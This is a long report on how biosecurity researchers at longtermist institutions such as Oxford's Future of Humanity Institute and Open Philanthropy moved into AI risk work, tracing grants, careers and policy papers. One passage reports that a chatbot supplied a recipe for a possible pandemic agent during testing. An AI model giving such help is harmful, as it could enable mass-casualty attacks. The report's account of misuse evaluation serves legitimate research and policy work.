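# How biosecurity researchers from longtermist institutions moved into AI risk work

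## The question, the communities involved and how membership can be judged

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and respond to the deliberate or accidental release of harmful biological agents. From about 2023 it came to include testing whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, could help someone make a biological weapon. AI companies and governments needed people who understood pathogens for this testing. Many of the people they found had already held biosecurity posts at organisations that aimed to protect humanity's long-run future, and some of those organisations had employed AI risk researchers for years. These biologists can be seen as newcomers to AI risk work or as existing members of the same community who changed subject. Which description is used affects whether AI risk work appears to have become more diverse.

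Biosecurity is only loosely one field. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes it as a mix of laboratory security, public health work and international diplomacy, with a growing focus on AI, and notes that no single US federal agency has ever been in charge of it. A virologist, a hospital doctor and a weapons inspector can all spend their careers in biosecurity and share almost no training. Much of their work concerns outbreaks and accidents of ordinary size, while a smaller part concerns global catastrophic biological risk, which is the risk of a biological event severe enough to do lasting damage to civilisation worldwide.

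Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per unit of money or effort. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the Oxford research institute where he worked, Sandberg (2024) traces the movement's theory to the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. An early paper of Ord's showed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a funder who does not compare them can easily lose 99% of the possible benefit. The movement extended the comparison from programmes to whole causes, and its members expect to change fields when the ranking changes. One contributor to an online discussion among effective altruists, *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, likened the movement to a university or a signpost, because people learn where they could do the most good and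 then go and work there.

Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future, including people not yet born, is a leading moral priority. Longtermists argue that a person's wellbeing counts the same whenever that person lives, and that future people may vastly outnumber those alive today. A longtermist institution is an organisation founded, or mainly funded, to reduce risks to humanity's long-run future. Its employees do not necessarily hold longtermist views.

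AI governance is research and policy work on how governments and companies should control the development and use of AI. It developed alongside technical AI safety, which tries to make AI systems behave well. According to Sandberg, the Oxford institute added a governance team in 2017 because a technical solution would not guarantee that developers built and released AI safely.

### Pandemics and AI on one list

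Longtermists grouped engineered pandemics and advanced AI together well before language models existed. The clearest early record is *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a book of essays by specialists on dangers from asteroid impacts to totalitarian government. Baum (2009), in a review for *Risk Analysis*, counted thirteen risks with a chapter each. Pandemics, biotechnology and AI are among them.

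The editors admitted that their central term lacked a sharp definition. They counted an event that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars as a global catastrophe, excluded one that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, and did not draw a precise line between the two. They graded each risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects them) and its probability. Existential risks, which threaten to end intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently reduce its prospects, are at the extreme end of both scope and intensity.

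Counting future people greatly increases the expected harm from human extinction. The usual measure of a risk is the probability of the event multiplied by the harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion lives comes to eight million expected deaths. If each living person would otherwise have a hundred successors, and their lives count equally, the same chance comes to about 800 million. Bostrom and Cirkovic note that for many ethical theories that add up value across people, maximising expected value means, in practice, minimising existential risk. They concede that this depends on how much weight one gives to people who may never exist, which has long been controversial.

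The editors gave several reasons for one group of people to study such different dangers together. These disasters would do much of their damage in the same way, through the breakdown of social order. The same errors of judgement distort thinking about all of them. Money and attention are also scarce, so someone has to compare the risks. People who study risks separately may fix on whichever danger has caught the public's imagination and neglect a worse one. The need for comparison did most to shape later careers, because it calls for funders and researchers who are committed to reducing the whole set of risks rather than any one of them.

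The book's editors placed biotechnology under hostile acts and AI under unintended consequences, but they warned that such sorting was often arbitrary, and the two fields have more in common than it suggests. Christopher Chyba and Ali Nouri's chapter reviewed biotechnology, which, unlike nuclear weapons, needs no rare materials and fits into a small, easily hidden laboratory. Its products can spread across the world from the point of release. The editors' summary adds some recent warnings. Australian researchers who wanted to make mice infertile added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that it killed every animal, including vaccinated ones. Other scientists had built the polio virus from chemicals that anyone could order. Natural disease had recently killed six or seven orders of magnitude more people than state weapons programmes, terrorists and laboratory accidents combined, so the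 case for alarm rested on how the technology was expected to develop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* made the case for alarm about AI. He imagined a machine far more capable than any human, which would reshape the world to suit the goals its builders had given it, even if they had specified those goals badly. Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that AI, unlike pandemics, was neither an ongoing nor an imminent danger. They expected biotechnology to become a substantial risk within about a decade, if it was not one already, and AI to rise in prominence over a somewhat longer period. Someone who took up these risks in the order they were expected would have started with biology and then moved to AI.

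Baum observed that separate research communities had traditionally studied each of these risks, and that AI and nanotechnology lacked strong institutional support. Biosecurity already had public health agencies, a weapons treaty and trained specialists, while research on catastrophic AI risk had very little. An institution that wanted to work on all of these risks could therefore hire biologists from an existing profession or train young ones itself, but it had to build most of the AI field.

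By 2017 the pairing of biosecurity and AI had moved from an academic volume into the effective altruism movement's career advice. Claire Zabel, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave effective altruists a talk on biosecurity as a cause alongside AI, farm animal welfare and global poverty (Zabel 2017). She told them that they had known about biosecurity for a while but had not explored it as deeply as the other causes, and she explained how biological risks differ from those of advanced AI. Local groups adopted the same ranking. Effective Altruism New Zealand's page *Biosecurity* lists the subject under "Safeguarding the Future" and gives possible human extinction as the reason for working on it.

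In 2023 the two risks began to overlap. People had long worried that an AI system might pursue goals of its own, and now they also worried that someone might use a chatbot to help make a biological weapon. Judging that newer danger takes more than computer science. A tester has to know which steps in making a pathogen most people fail at, whether the model's advice on those steps is right, and whether the same advice was already in a textbook. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how one such tester, the biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande, carried a dozen test tubes into the White House grounds. The tubes held the ingredients for a possible pandemic agent, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

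Expert opinion on the danger changed quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that researchers from several universities and companies reviewed the literature in December 2024 and concluded, partly from tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, that current models posed no immediate risk. By April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its assessment. That year an AI governance organisation also published a full report on bioterrorism, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), which set out to turn tests of what a model can do into estimates of risk.

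### Newcomers, or the same people on a new subject

On one reading, the biosecurity people who entered AI risk work were newcomers who brought virology, epidemiology and arms control, along with methods such as laboratory trials and inspections, to a field of philosophers and computer scientists. Writers mostly imply this reading and seldom argue for it. It is implied in the portrait of Casagrande, whose credentials come from biochemistry and weapons inspection, and in a comment in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, written after the British government had set up an AI taskforce. The commenter said that AI safety was no longer neglected, because major governments had taken an interest and people from many disciplines were contributing, and guessed that the taskforce and related British groups must have hired a hundred people. But the range of disciplines does not show where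 the biologists among the new arrivals had worked before.

A rival view is that these researchers changed only their subject, because they came from the same offices, took money from the same funder and shared a ranking of causes. Several people have argued for parts of this view. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) brought several communities together, and how career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions spread those ideas. Shazeda Ahmed, who presented the research in a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, stressed that members of this community had since spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. On this account, a biologist who moves from a policy institute to an AI company may still be in the same community.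 This is a general argument, and whether it fits a particular biologist depends on that person's career.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made a blunter version of the criticism, about money, in *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn reviewed papers that policy documents had cited as evidence that openly released language models would help bioterrorists, judged most of the evidence worthless, and complained that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the bad papers. James Smith replied that 1a3orn had left out research, also funded by Open Philanthropy, arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk. Smith's example shows that the foundation did not always fund the same conclusion, but it still funded much of the literature. 1a3orn's tally does not show that the money made the papers bad, because a foundation that funds most of a small field will have funded most of its weak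 papers as well as most of its strong ones.

One participant in the forum discussion reported that people in global health sometimes felt out of place at effective altruism conferences as AI came to dominate them, and that the feeling was strongest among those outside biosecurity. This is one person's impression, but it gives the shared-community reading some support, because it is what one would expect if biosecurity people were already comfortable there.

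The dispute matters because AI safety has a reputation for being closed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which avoided academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Biologists from outside that ecosystem might supply some of those strengths. Those who had spent their careers inside it would bring knowledge of biology, but it is much less clear that they would question its priorities.

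The two readings can both be true, since one is about discipline and the other about institutions. For example, a virologist who spent three years at a longtermist institute before first testing a language model was new to AI but had already been a colleague of AI risk researchers. Only career histories can show how common such people are.

### Five groups and three dates

People can be classified by where and when they trained, when they first held a longtermist post or grant, and when they first worked on AI. Most fall into one of five groups based on the order of these events.

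| Group | Who belongs to it | What to look for in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Existing member | Someone who trained or worked in biosecurity at a longtermist institution before working on AI | A longtermist biosecurity post early in the career, with AI work later |
| Recruited specialist | Someone with an established career in biology or biosecurity before a longtermist institution hired or backed them | Years of professional work before the first longtermist post or grant |
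| Funded partner | Someone at an organisation of other origin that takes substantial longtermist money | An employer older than its longtermist grants, or founded for other purposes |
| Independent specialist | Someone who came to AI risk work with no earlier post at, or grant from, a longtermist institution on the public record | AI work with no longtermist date before it |
| Joint entrant | Someone whose first post in either field already combined AI and biosecurity | A first post that covers both subjects |

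Some people fit two rows. For example, a professor of microbiology who takes a longtermist biosecurity post at fifty and later turns to AI counts as a recruited specialist, because they already had an established career. A degree alone is not an established career, so a doctor who went almost straight from medical school to a longtermist institute counts as an existing member.

Joint entrants are harder to identify than the table suggests, because a person's current job title does not show what their first job was. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, interviewed Richard Moulange, who manages AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute. He has a Cambridge doctorate in biostatistical machine learning and looks like a joint entrant, but he would not be one if he had held an earlier post in only one of the two fields.

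The date of a person's first AI work also depends on what counts as AI work. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines a simple definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. By that test, a biologist joins the field on the day of their first experiment with a chatbot. The paper argues that this definition doesn't fit well with how AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field. The broad test is still better for dating careers, because it relies on what a person did and not on anyone else's view of who belongs.

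This report judges membership only from public professional records and people's own statements, as found in staff pages, CVs, grant databases, publications and interviews. It does not guess at private beliefs, and it does not treat a grant as evidence that the recipient accepted the funder's philosophy.

The rule is strict because people often apply the label "effective altruist" to others. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* calls Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, and several people who wrote a RAND report on protecting AI models "strongly connected to the EA community". That phrase could cover a past job, a grant, a circle of friends or a moral conviction, and only the first two leave a record that others can check. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes large numbers of people who once called themselves effective altruists and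 now say only that they work on AI safety. Dropping the name doesn't change a person's employment history, so the five groups are based on jobs, grants and dates. The public record is also incomplete, and one undisclosed grant would be enough to move an independent specialist into another group.

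## The biosecurity group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, with three years of funding. He wanted a small group that could study large questions about humanity's prospects without the usual academic pressures. It began with three salaried researchers, who spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement. Anders Sandberg, one of the three, recalls that AI became a main subject around 2011, when the institute began hiring technical AI safety researchers and Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller about machines far more capable than people. Biosecurity specialists came later, partly because a funder thought the institute knew too little biology.

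### A biosecurity post inside an AI grant

That funder was Open Philanthropy, which paid for a single appointment in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017) reports a grant of £88,922 to hire Piers Millett. In March 2017 the foundation gave a further £1,620,452 in general support. It classified this second grant under risks from advanced AI, but its staff considered the two grants part of the same gift and had separated them only for logistical reasons.

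Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) gives the reasons for both grants. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, admired Bostrom's work on AI and thought the researchers' values aligned with effective altruism. But the foundation judged the institute's technical proficiency in machine learning and biotechnology "somewhat limited", and it worried that the researchers would lose credibility or miss important points when they wrote about either. It hoped that Millett would fix the weakness in biotechnology. The institute planned to use most of the money to add £1 million to its reserves, which would then cover a little over a year's spending, and to hire junior staff.

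In the same year, the institute founded its AI governance team under Allan Dafoe. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes a much larger award in July 2018, of up to £13,428,434 over three years (Sandberg's figure is £13.3 million). It funded work on AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy, the study of how present actions might affect humanity's long-term future. The largest parts were for a training programme and for recruiting and retaining researchers in biosecurity and AI governance. The foundation made part of the money conditional on successful hiring, and this condition became a problem two years later.

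The training programme was the Research Scholars Programme, which opened in 2018 under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt and gave young researchers two years at the institute. Doctoral scholarships also began that year, for Oxford students in subjects including clinical medicine, zoology, law and computer science. Sandberg explains that the institute wanted the scholars because applicants for its ordinary jobs had often seemed too attached to narrow topics and too uninterested in linking their research with anyone else's. A biologist who came in through the programme had therefore been selected for willingness to look beyond biology, which makes a later move to AI less surprising.

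### Shared rooms and joint papers

At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff in Littlegate House in central Oxford. They put desks wherever they could and stood through crowded research meetings. Sandberg often did not reach his office because colleagues drew him into conversations on the way. The institute's biosecurity and AI governance teams shared seminars, a lunchroom and some concepts.

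One such concept was the information hazard, Bostrom's term for true information that can do harm when it spreads. In 2019 Gregory Lewis, Millett, Sandberg and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who later went to Open Philanthropy, applied it to biotechnology with Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist from outside the institute. Research that helps someone make a vaccine may also help someone cause an outbreak, so scientists have to consider who else will read their papers.

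A second idea, the unilateralist's curse, shows why individual good judgement may not be enough. Suppose twenty laboratories hold the same dangerous result, publishing it would do more harm than good, and each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That chance rises with more laboratories, even if each is careful. The same arithmetic applies to AI developers each deciding whether to release a powerful model for anyone to download. Bostrom wrote a paper in 2017 on how open AI development should be. A biosecurity researcher at the institute would have encountered this problem well before language models made it urgent.

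The two teams also published together. A 2020 paper in *Nature Communications* discussed genetic engineering attribution, which means tracing an engineered organism to the laboratory that made it. Lewis was the first author, and his co-authors included Dafoe and Jade Leung of the AI governance team. This is modest evidence that the teams were close, since the long author list doesn't show who wrote what and several of the other authors worked at American universities. Still, two AI governance researchers had co-authored a biology paper about three years before companies began testing chatbots for biological misuse.

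*Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, is stronger evidence because its eleven authors had to agree on a set of recommendations to the government, which takes more common ground than contributing to a scientific paper. They included Leung and Markus Anderljung from AI governance, Lewis, Millett and Cassidy Nelson from biosecurity, and Toby Ord, the institute's philosopher of existential risk.

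Covid-19 drew staff from other parts of the institute into pandemic work. The biosecurity team noticed the outbreak in early 2020 and told colleagues to prepare to work from home. Institute researchers then set up a forecasting project that advised officials in several governments. Jan Brauner led a study of which government measures had slowed the virus, which Sandberg ranks among the ten most cited papers in the history of *Science*. Researchers at the institute changed subject easily, and Brauner later co-wrote a survey of AI researchers' expectations.

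The overlap was limited, though. The AI researchers held a workshop on malicious uses of AI in 2017 and published an influential report on it the next year, but most of their work concerned harm from AI systems themselves, with no malicious human involved. A biosecurity researcher could work among them for years and learn a great deal about uncontrollable machines without studying how a terrorist might use a chatbot. When that question became pressing, AI risk researchers had to move towards biosecurity as well.

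### The freeze and the departures

Starting in 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, barred it from raising money and hiring. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the hiring freeze began in late 2020 and that the university occasionally relaxed it after negotiation. The AI governance team, by then the institute's largest, left in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 headcount. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

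The biologists do not seem to have left simply because the institute lost interest in biosecurity, since the AI governance team left too. Sandberg says that team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. The funder had not lost interest either. A large part of the 2018 award went unspent because the institute could not hire, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3.1 million for the institute's programmes for early-career researchers.

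The freeze does not account for every departure. Research scholars had two-year places and would have left anyway, so the freeze mainly prevented the institute from replacing them. The institute also liked to develop a neglected subject, show that progress was possible and then hand it to others, so some of its people would have taken biosecurity elsewhere even under a friendlier faculty.

Blame is also harder to assign than the former staff suggest. Sandberg calls the last years a gradual suffocation by bureaucracy, but he worked there from 2006 and wrote the history as an epitaph. Ough spoke to many former staff but got only a general statement from the university, and the magazine that published the article takes money from Open Philanthropy. The article does include criticism from insiders. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once the institute's administrator, wrote that it was repeatedly and badly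 hurt by being uncooperative. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 and wrote a letter criticizing Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Better management might have prevented or softened the freeze.

In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. Bostrom repudiated it, and the university suspended him during an investigation that ended in his favour that August. The controversy is another possible cause of the fall in staff numbers, but it cannot explain much of it, because numbers had fallen well before the email became public.

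The freeze is a good explanation of why a biosecurity researcher at the institute needed a new employer, but explaining why that researcher then took up AI requires looking at individual careers.

### Four careers

Millett came to Oxford from arms control. He had worked for the United Nations in Geneva on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Open Philanthropy paid for his post because he had expertise that the institute lacked.

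Lewis is harder to classify. In addition to the papers on information hazards and attribution, he and David Manheim compiled a dataset of incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which human error or intent exposed people to dangerous pathogens. He was also among the staff whom the British parliament invited to present their work. All of this is biosecurity, and Sandberg mentions no AI post for Lewis or for Millett. Both men clearly belonged to a community that included AI risk researchers, but its members did not have to change subject. If Lewis later took up AI, he would count as an existing member of that community, but on this evidence he had not done so.

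Nelson moved into AI risk work from a background in medicine and public health. According to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*, she trained in medicine at the University of Queensland and in public health at the University of Melbourne, then worked in Australia as a doctor in biosecurity and communicable disease. She also advised the World Health Organization in Geneva and a biodefence commission in Washington. At Oxford, she co-led the institute's biosecurity team while writing a doctorate on detecting new pandemic pathogens.

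Her next employer, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, works on biosecurity, AI and how governments manage extreme risks. She joined it in 2021 or later to lead its biosecurity policy, and changed subject only after that. She had already written *Future Proof* with the centre's founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, and with Jess Whittlestone, whom the centre's *Our Team* page lists as head of AI policy.

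Nelson's later AI work came out of that job. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, which she wrote with Smith, Rose and a fourth author, advises ministers on AI tools for biology.

For now, Nelson seems better described as an existing member than as a recruited specialist, because she was still a doctoral student when she left the institute. The label depends on how long she practised in Australia, which the centre's announcement does not include, and a few years of public health work before Oxford would make her a recruited specialist. In either case, she learned medicine from people with no stake in longtermism and then spent her time at Oxford in an institute where AI was the leading concern.

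Jonas Sandbrink fits the label of existing member more easily. He studied medical sciences at Oxford as an undergraduate and researched vaccines and the epidemiology of infectious disease, then worked with the Future of Humanity Institute on catastrophic biological risks. A biography at the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, lists his later posts as biological security adviser at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, and biosecurity adviser to the AI company Google DeepMind. It does not include a post at the UK AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to test advanced models, but it is undated, so he could have taken one afterwards.

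Sandbrink also learned from other institutions. He held fellowships at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Council on Strategic Risks, and consulted for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, all American organisations concerned with security or public health. But he had no established career before he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and he had already been a colleague of people who studied AI risk by the time he advised an AI company.

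### What Sandbrink brought to AI risk

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguished between language models and biological design tools, which many discussions of AI and biological weapons had conflated. People working on AI and biology still use this distinction. Language models, trained mostly on text, can explain, advise and help plan. Biological design tools, trained on biological data such as protein sequences, can help scientists design new proteins and may one day help design whole organisms.

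They matter for different people. A language model mainly helps someone with little training, because it brings scattered knowledge together and explains it at the reader's level. A design tool is of little use to that person, but it may let an expert make something worse than nature has produced. Sandbrink's main worry was the combination:

| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
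| **Without design tools** | Few people can cause harm on a large scale | More people can reach existing capabilities |
| **With design tools** | Skilled groups can cause greater harm than before | More people can reach those greater capabilities |

The part of Sandbrink's argument most useful to AI researchers concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists seldom write down. Sceptics had long said that lacking it would stop an amateur who had only a textbook or a chatbot. Sandbrink divided it into three kinds: physical skill, such as handling a pipette; small adjustments that experienced people make and could explain if asked; and knowledge spread across a team whose members know different things. A chatbot can do little about the first, but a good AI assistant might supply much of the other two. This distinction gave testers something definite to measure, and drawing it took familiarity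 with laboratories.

In one exercise, students without scientific training had used chatbots to gather worrying information within an hour. Sandbrink pointed out that no comparison group had been given the same task with an ordinary search engine, and he asked for controlled studies of "uplift", meaning how much an AI system helps a person beyond what the internet already offers. He called the risks largely speculative at that stage. He proposed independent tests before a model's release, more thought about which models to release openly, and a legal requirement for companies that make synthetic DNA to check their orders. Checking orders would improve biosecurity even if AI turned out to add very little danger.

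Sandbrink's paper contains evidence for calling him either a newcomer or an insider. The science came from his medical and biological education, while the funding for his doctorate and some of the criticism of the paper came from the network around the institute. In the acknowledgements, he thanked Anderljung, an AI governance co-author of *Future Proof*, for comments, and stated that Open Philanthropy funded his doctorate and that the opinions were his alone.

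Nelson and her colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience applied the distinction to policy. Smith and colleagues argue that specialised biological tools need different treatment from general-purpose models. A government can test a chatbot before release, but they thought such tests impractical for the many narrow tools that biologists use. They recommended that officials instead regularly review the scientific literature and consult experts. They also wanted voluntary guidelines for developers and publicly funded research on technical safeguards. They advised against regulation for the time being because, they said, nobody yet understood the risks well enough to write sensible rules.

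### A joint entrant

Richard Moulange, Nelson's colleague at the centre, came to the subject from machine learning. At Cambridge he studied whether biomedical models stay reliable on data unlike their training data. In 2023 he had a summer fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. A biography at the Federation of American Scientists credits him with two papers from that summer, one on the risks and benefits of open-source AI and one on governing biological design tools. He then worked on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where he had also been a contractor. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in January 2026, says he has since gone on secondment to the British government.

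Moulange's first known policy post covered both biosecurity and AI, so he entered the two fields together rather than moving from biosecurity to AI. But the organisation that gave him the fellowship had been the Future of Humanity Institute's AI governance team until two years before.

Moulange told 80,000 Hours that he was the only fellow in his year working on biology, and that his career probably benefited because there were few people like him at the time. He has since supported a fellowship run by ERA, an AI safety training organisation, that teaches biosecurity to people who know machine learning and AI safety to people who know biology. Its graduates can start out in both fields at once, as he did, without first spending years in a biosecurity team.

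## Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme and the careers it paid for

Open Philanthropy paid for Millett's post at Oxford, much of the institute's later hiring and Sandbrink's doctorate. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, also ran its own biosecurity programme, which developed alongside its work on AI.

The foundation's interest in biosecurity goes back to 2013. An early review by Coefficient Giving cites a conversation that July with the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm for the point that a pandemic would have much the same global effects whether it came from nature or a laboratory. The reviewers also looked at the controversy over experiments meant to make H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, and had seen no systematic assessment of the risks of such research. Grants began around 2015. By 2017, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat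 That Could Kill 30 Million People*, biosecurity and AI were the foundation's two main priorities among catastrophic risks. The foundation justified a $16 million grant to Johns Hopkins University, then its largest in the field, partly by arguing that hardly anyone was working on global catastrophic biological risks.

Open Philanthropy's website listed biosecurity under "Global Catastrophic Risks", together with AI, forecasting and a programme to bring more people into work on these risks. Public health policy and global health research came under a different heading, although most biosecurity specialists would have expected biosecurity to be grouped with public health rather than AI risk.

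The programme has since made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. That is about 6% of the more than $4 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014, a total taken from a summary of its home page on the reference site Longterm Wiki. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists a team of eleven. The AI programme is now a separate fund, Navigating Transformative AI.

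The AI and biosecurity funds were separate, but their spending sometimes overlapped. In January 2022 the foundation put $2,869,940 into a Technology Policy Fellowship, which trained and mentored people and then matched them with an organisation for full-time work on "AI or biosecurity policy", according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. Open Philanthropy filed the award under both programmes. Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* lists a March 2025 grant of $37,000, classed as AI spending, to measure how well a group of experts working together does on a virology test designed for AI models.

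### Who got the scholarships

Claire Zabel, who gave a talk on biosecurity to effective altruists in 2017, investigated Open Philanthropy's first round of early-career funding the following year. The foundation's *Early-Career Funding for Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* describes an award of about $570,000 over three years to five interns, master's students and doctoral students, an average of roughly $38,000 per person per year.

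The terms of the last round, which closed in October 2022, are still online in Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity Scholarships*. People early in their careers could apply from any country for funding for a master's degree, a doctorate or a shorter project. For degrees, the foundation covered tuition, living costs and travel. The degree did not have to be in biosecurity, but applicants had to explain how it would lead to a relevant career. Shorter projects included internships at think tanks, summers in university laboratories and studies that might help someone start a new biosecurity organisation. Applicants sent a CV, academic transcripts, and a proposal and personal statement of up to 500 words each. The statement had to cover their motives and their broader views on global catastrophic risks.

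Open Philanthropy said it wanted to reduce risks to humanity's long-run future, and it aimed its biosecurity scholarship at people whose main interest in biological catastrophe was its effect on that future. It referred longtermists with other main interests to a general scholarship, which paid out $4,830,145 in 2022, about twice as much as the biosecurity one, according to the foundation.

The scheme selected applicants by what they said they cared about, which an ordinary doctoral grant in virology would not do. A scholarship does not prove that a student held those beliefs, because an ambitious applicant can write 500 words about the distant future without meaning them.

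Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Its records, starting with *Early-Career Funding for Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, give the latest figures for the three middle rounds.

| Round | Date of award | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | May 2018 | about $570,000 | Open Philanthropy |
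| 2019–2020 | July 2020 | $1,357,237 | Good Ventures |
| 2021 | January 2021 | $2,266,728 | Good Ventures |
| 2022 | January 2022 | $2,426,491 | Good Ventures |
| 2023 | November 2022 | $352,312 | Open Philanthropy |

The amounts are estimates because tuition fees and exchange rates change, and the foundation has revised some of the figures. For example, it first listed the 2021 round at $2,144,789.

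Funding fell by roughly three-quarters in 2023, from about $3.4 million to about $870,000, if two other awards were separate sums. Without them, the fall was 85%. Good Ventures' *Early-Career Funding for GCBRs* has a second entry for January 2022, of $985,926, with the same purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity Fellowships* records $520,252 for early-career people in January 2023, from the budget for building the community of people who work on catastrophic risks. The cause of the fall may have been a general tightening of funding standards. The programme's head later defended an unrelated health policy grant by saying that the foundation's bar for funding had been lower when he made it. A general scheme for career development and career changes has since replaced the scholarships, so the money for young biosecurity researchers did not necessarily stop in 2023.

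The five rounds in the table total about $7 million, less than 3% of what the programme has given away. If every recipient had received as much as the first five did on average, that would have supported about sixty people. The true number could easily be half that, since some doctorates cost far more than an internship. Even thirty would matter in a field where, by the programme head's count, fewer than 100 people work full-time on the worst biological catastrophes.

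It is unknown how many scholarship holders later worked on AI. The foundation let them review its 2018 page before publication but did not name them there or on later pages. Three people have identified themselves or appear in other grants, but they are not a reliable guide to the other recipients. Sandbrink was already writing about AI and biological misuse in 2023, while the foundation was funding his doctorate. A researcher who writes as Nadia, and who declared a biosecurity scholarship in a forum post, worked on protective equipment. Oliver Crook did not hold a scholarship as far as the record shows, but Open Philanthropy gave Oxford $40,000 for his work on tracing engineered organisms to their makers. He now runs an Oxford group in protein chemistry and machine learning, and MATS's *Oliver Crook* lists him as a mentor on biosecurity and AI for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers.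 Machine learning is part of his science, so he is hardly a biologist who left for AI.

Scholarship recipients also fit poorly into the five groups. A student who used the scholarship at an ordinary university never worked at a longtermist institution and had no established career from which the foundation could recruit them. "Existing member" is the closest label, because a longtermist funder chose the student and paid for the training, but this is a weaker tie than two years of working with colleagues at Littlegate House.

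### From Oxford to the grants budget

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had written about information hazards with Lewis and Millett at the Future of Humanity Institute, was the investigator for the 2021 round. He has a background in economics and worked as a researcher at a personalised medicine start-up before Oxford. He then spent five years at the institute, first as a programme manager and later as director of research, and helped develop its biosecurity work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. He also has an Oxford doctorate in zoology and held a Johns Hopkins fellowship for future leaders in biosecurity. He learned the subject largely at a longtermist institute, and now heads the biosecurity programme at the largest longtermist funder, where he decides which projects it supports.

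Before Snyder-Beattie had a biosecurity budget, he and Millett set out the reasoning in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They compared the cost-effectiveness of reducing extinction-level biological risks with that of existing biosecurity work. They accepted that human extinction from bioweapons was improbable, but found that once they counted future generations, reducing the risk could still be a better use of money than reducing smaller risks, even on conservative estimates.

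By the same reasoning, AI is a higher priority than biology, and Snyder-Beattie accepts this. In a comment collected in *Biosecurity at Open Phil*, he called AI "substantially more important than bio", at least if only longtermist considerations count. He stayed in biosecurity nonetheless, and when Wiblin asked him why in August 2025, he answered that biological risk is tractable and extremely neglected. He put the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1–3% within our lifetimes. Even for someone who puts extinction from AI at 30%, he argued, those two advantages could make up the difference. On those figures, extinction from AI is ten to thirty times as likely, so his argument works only if biology is very neglected.

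Much of what he funds is physical defence. The plan he described to Wiblin has four parts, and medicine comes last because even a fast vaccine may arrive too late. The first part is a stockpile of elastomeric respirators, reusable masks made of rubber-like material. Each mask reduces the wearer's exposure about a hundredfold, so if two people both wear one when they meet, exposure falls by a factor of about 10,000. A $10 mask that lasts 20 years in storage costs 50 cents per person per year. Equipping 30 million essential workers would cost $300 million, more than the published total for all the programme's grants.

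The second part is cleaning indoor air, for instance with propylene glycol, the vapour used in fog machines, which is safe to breathe and kills airborne microbes. The third is detection, in which laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in sewage so they could notice a new pathogen without knowing what to look for.

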